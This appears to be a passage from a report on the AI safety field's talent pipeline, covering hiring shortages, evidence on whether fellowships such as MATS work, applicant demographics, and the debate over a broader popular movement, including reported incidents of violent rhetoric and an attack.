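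This shortage also explains why employers give so much weight to references from people they know. Hiring the wrong person wastes the time of senior staff who are already overstretched. Interviewees put little trust in ordinary academic references, because professors praise nearly all their students. They put a lot of trust in the judgement of an AI safety researcher whose standards they know. An equally able newcomer may have nobody to vouch for her, and fellowships such as MATS exist partly to supply that reference.

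Kidd divides technical researchers into three types:

- Connectors turn theoretical arguments about risk into new kinds of experiment, and often found organisations.
- Iterators run the experiments and improve on them. Most employers have wanted these.
- Amplifiers manage people and projects. Kidd said that organisations of 10 to 30 staff wanted them most.

He expected amplifiers to become the scarcest type within a year or two. Some teams were growing so fast that one manager at Anthropic had 18 people reporting to them. He said Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and FAR.AI was doubling, so the best candidates could still find work easily.

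AI coding tools may make it harder for beginners to get hired. Teichman's interviewees said that experienced engineers noticed when a tool had produced badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it and someone else had to rewrite it. Employers expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. They had an obvious interest in asking for better candidates, and 23 interviews can't measure a labour market, but Kidd gives much the same account from the applicants' side.

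Policy work was short of people with government experience. Many technically able candidates didn't know how agencies and congressional committees worked, or how to deal with officials who disagreed with them. A civil servant with 15 years' experience might therefore be more useful than another promising graduate. If public concern persuaded a few hundred such civil servants to change careers, it could relieve the shortage much more than thousands of extra student applications.

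Operations jobs, such as finance and human resources, don't require special knowledge of AI, but they are no easier to get at MATS. Kidd says MATS hires about 2% of applicants for these jobs because so many people apply.

### What programmes report about their graduates

BlueDot Impact reports that 5% of the people on its 2022 alignment course were working on AI safety when they took it, and that 37% were doing so when it later followed up. Kidd said that 80% of the 446 people who had completed MATS had gone on to permanent jobs in the field, though that figure includes some independent researchers living on grants.

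Neither figure shows how many people the programme added. Someone who signs up for a course on AI alignment is already interested, and the field was expanding quickly while BlueDot's students were looking for work. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the course, made the same point in 2024, according to Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, checked what 17 programmes had published about their results:

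| What the programme published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with similar people who didn't take part | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before the programme ran | 0 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Cautions alongside its headline figure | 2 |

MATS was among the more open programs. In one of its alumni surveys, 46% replied. If Kidd's 80% rested on a survey with that response rate, the true share of alumni working in AI safety could be anywhere from 37%, if none of those who didn't reply did, to 91%, if all of them did. In a second survey, of 123 alumni, MATS warned that successful people were more likely to respond.

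Rocket and colleagues found that in winter 2023–24, mentors thought 41% of the scholars they evaluated could get a job offer from an AI safety team within a year, which is lower than Kidd's figure. Both could be accurate, because Kidd's figure covers people who have had longer to find a job, and most fellows now stay for a further six months or more.

Thirty per cent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that such motivated people would have entered the field anyway, and that MATS may be measuring how well it selects people instead of how much it helps them. She adds that even if a graduate would never have got a job without the fellowship, the field gains little if an equally good candidate would have filled it. Most programmes ignore this possibility, but it must often be true, since some posts attract hundreds of applicants.

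Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into the field sooner. In an earlier survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. MATS alumni have also founded organisations, and Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research wouldn't exist without MATS. A new organisation creates posts that otherwise wouldn't have existed for anyone to fill.

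Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who narrowly got into a programme with people who narrowly missed out, and checking 18 months later who works full time on AI safety. Selection near the cutoff is so uncertain that the two groups should be similar. The method wouldn't require rejecting strong applicants by lottery, which Kidd opposed because mentors choose their own fellows. But it would reveal little about the few outstanding people who may account for most of a programme's value.

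MATS could compare the 126 summer 2026 applicants who received offers with the 63 on the waiting list. The comparison would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 20 percentage points in the share working in the field, such as 80% against 60%. It would be imperfect, because mentors preferred the applicants who received offers and some people on the waiting list may have got places later, but it would be better evidence than any of the 17 programmes has published.

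### Age, education, sex and background

Kidd said the median age of MATS fellows was 27. The youngest was 18 and the oldest between 55 and 60. About 20% had no bachelor's degree, mostly because they were still studying, and about 15% had a doctorate. Undergraduates made up a tenth of participants in 2023, so their share may have doubled, though Kidd was giving round figures in conversation.

According to MATS, the share of its applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2026, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%. MATS's table shows the doctoral share dropping to 8% in summer 2026, but that column adds up to only 75%, so the drop is probably a data error.

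More women have been applying to MATS. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* bases its figures on the applicants who stated their gender, who made up between 54% and 62% of all applicants in each cohort.

| MATS programme | Women as a share of applicants | Women as a share of those who met the mentors' standard |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 24% | 30% (14 of 47) |
| Summer 2025 | 27% | 21% (12 of 56) |
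| Winter 2026 | 29% | 31% (21 of 68) |
| Summer 2026 | 31% | 28% (30 of 107) |

The share of women among applicants rose by seven percentage points, but their share of those who met the standard showed no trend. The groups who met it were too small to show a change of a few points. Over the four rounds together, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men met the standard, which doesn't suggest a general bias in selection. The rise in women applicants is the clearest published example of a change in who applies, but nobody yet knows whether it has changed who gets in.

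About half of MATS's fellows are international, but its comparisons between rounds don't cover country or former occupation. The only evidence on former occupation is a handful of biographies. *Our Winter 2026 Fellows*, from ERA's fellowship in Cambridge, lists a former Google software engineer and a physicist who spent ten years as an investigative journalist. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a US Naval Academy graduate who works on autonomous aircraft for the Marine Corps, and a professor of public administration. Programmes like to publicise unusual fellows, so we can't tell from these cases how common career changers are or whether their number has grown.

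About 11% of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 26% of those who made a ranked list. Selection therefore left a group with closer ties to the field than applicants as a whole. There are no comparable figures for earlier rounds.

The balance of subjects has changed less at MATS than in the field as a whole. Kidd said the share of governance researchers there had stayed within a few per cent for two years. MATS chooses its mentors on the advice of 20 to 40 senior people, who have tended to rate governance proposals lower. Other fellowships specialise in policy. In summer 2026, at most 37 of MATS's 126 offers went to people who had chosen a policy or governance track, and some of those had also chosen technical tracks. A surge of public interest in regulating AI would change this little unless MATS also chose more governance mentors.

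### How broad the field should be

People in the field disagree about whether to recruit much more widely. Some fear that quality will fall. In 2023, MATS wrote that growing the field rapidly was a risk, and that slower, more careful research would make sense if advanced AI were a long way off. It still chose to expand because it thought time was short.

Because MATS's judgement of applicants is uncertain, a larger number of weak applicants means that a few more will get in by luck. A programme with perfect judgement would still pick the best applicants and lose only the time spent reading the extra applications. Critics worry more about able engineers who want a well-paid job in AI and have learned what to say about safety. Better tests of technical skill would let more of these people through. MATS's leaders accept that its fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on the arguments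 about why AI is dangerous, and they consider this an improvement.

Wider recruitment might also bring in people who question the field's assumptions. In a 2024 study of the culture of AI safety, Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors describe a community whose ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They drew on its online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. A student may read an argument on a forum, get advice from someone who agrees with it and then compete for a prize judged by people from the same circle. MATS's test of how applicants rank AI risks looks like a small example. It may favour people who have thought carefully about the subject or people who have read what the selectors have read, and usually it favours both.

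Some insiders share the criticism. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, cites a survey from about two years earlier in which 17 prominent figures in AI safety were asked about the community's mistakes. They most often mentioned overly theoretical arguments and insularity. The article argues that AI safety needs a popular movement, and that women, people in poorer countries and workers already harmed by AI are largely missing from the field.

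Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told Transformer that Congress would deal with AI one way or another, and that organised groups of voters would shape the result. He thinks AI safety advocates can't match the industry's money and have to find allies who care about jobs, children or surveillance. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, expects such an alliance to drop the issue of extinction risk as soon as it becomes inconvenient. In his view, the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's mild support for regulation, and a badly run popular movement could ruin both.

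The November 2026 elections gave some support to both views. Voters made AI an issue, as McCoy had hoped, but much of their anger was about data centres, the kind of drift Leicht had feared. The dispute also depends on what the field needs most. A larger movement could help pass a law, but it would do little for an employer looking for someone to supervise interpretability research.

It is also unclear whether protest groups bring in people unlike those already in the field. In March 2026, a San Francisco march called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Transformer describes them as mostly men and nearly all white, much like people in AI safety.

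Popular campaigns also carry a risk of extremism. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. One man's posts are weak evidence about a movement, and Transformer points out that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might have predicted. An organised group may even give angry people a nonviolent outlet. But a single attack can damage the reputation of researchers who had nothing to do with it.

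Campaign groups offer a way into paid work for people who can't train a model. The 2025 headcount lists nine advocacy organisations with about 79 full-time staff, roughly 7% of the field. Organisations that started this work in 2023 or later employed 46 of those staff, including 20 at PauseAI and 10 at ControlAI. Most people who march or write to their representatives are volunteers, so they don't count as entrants.

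John Sherman entered the field this way. He had worked in television and video for decades and knew nothing about AI until he read Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time. He went on to run the AI Risk Network, which explains AI risk to the general public, and the Center for AI Safety hired him as its director of public engagement. The center parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words. He now runs his own non-profit.
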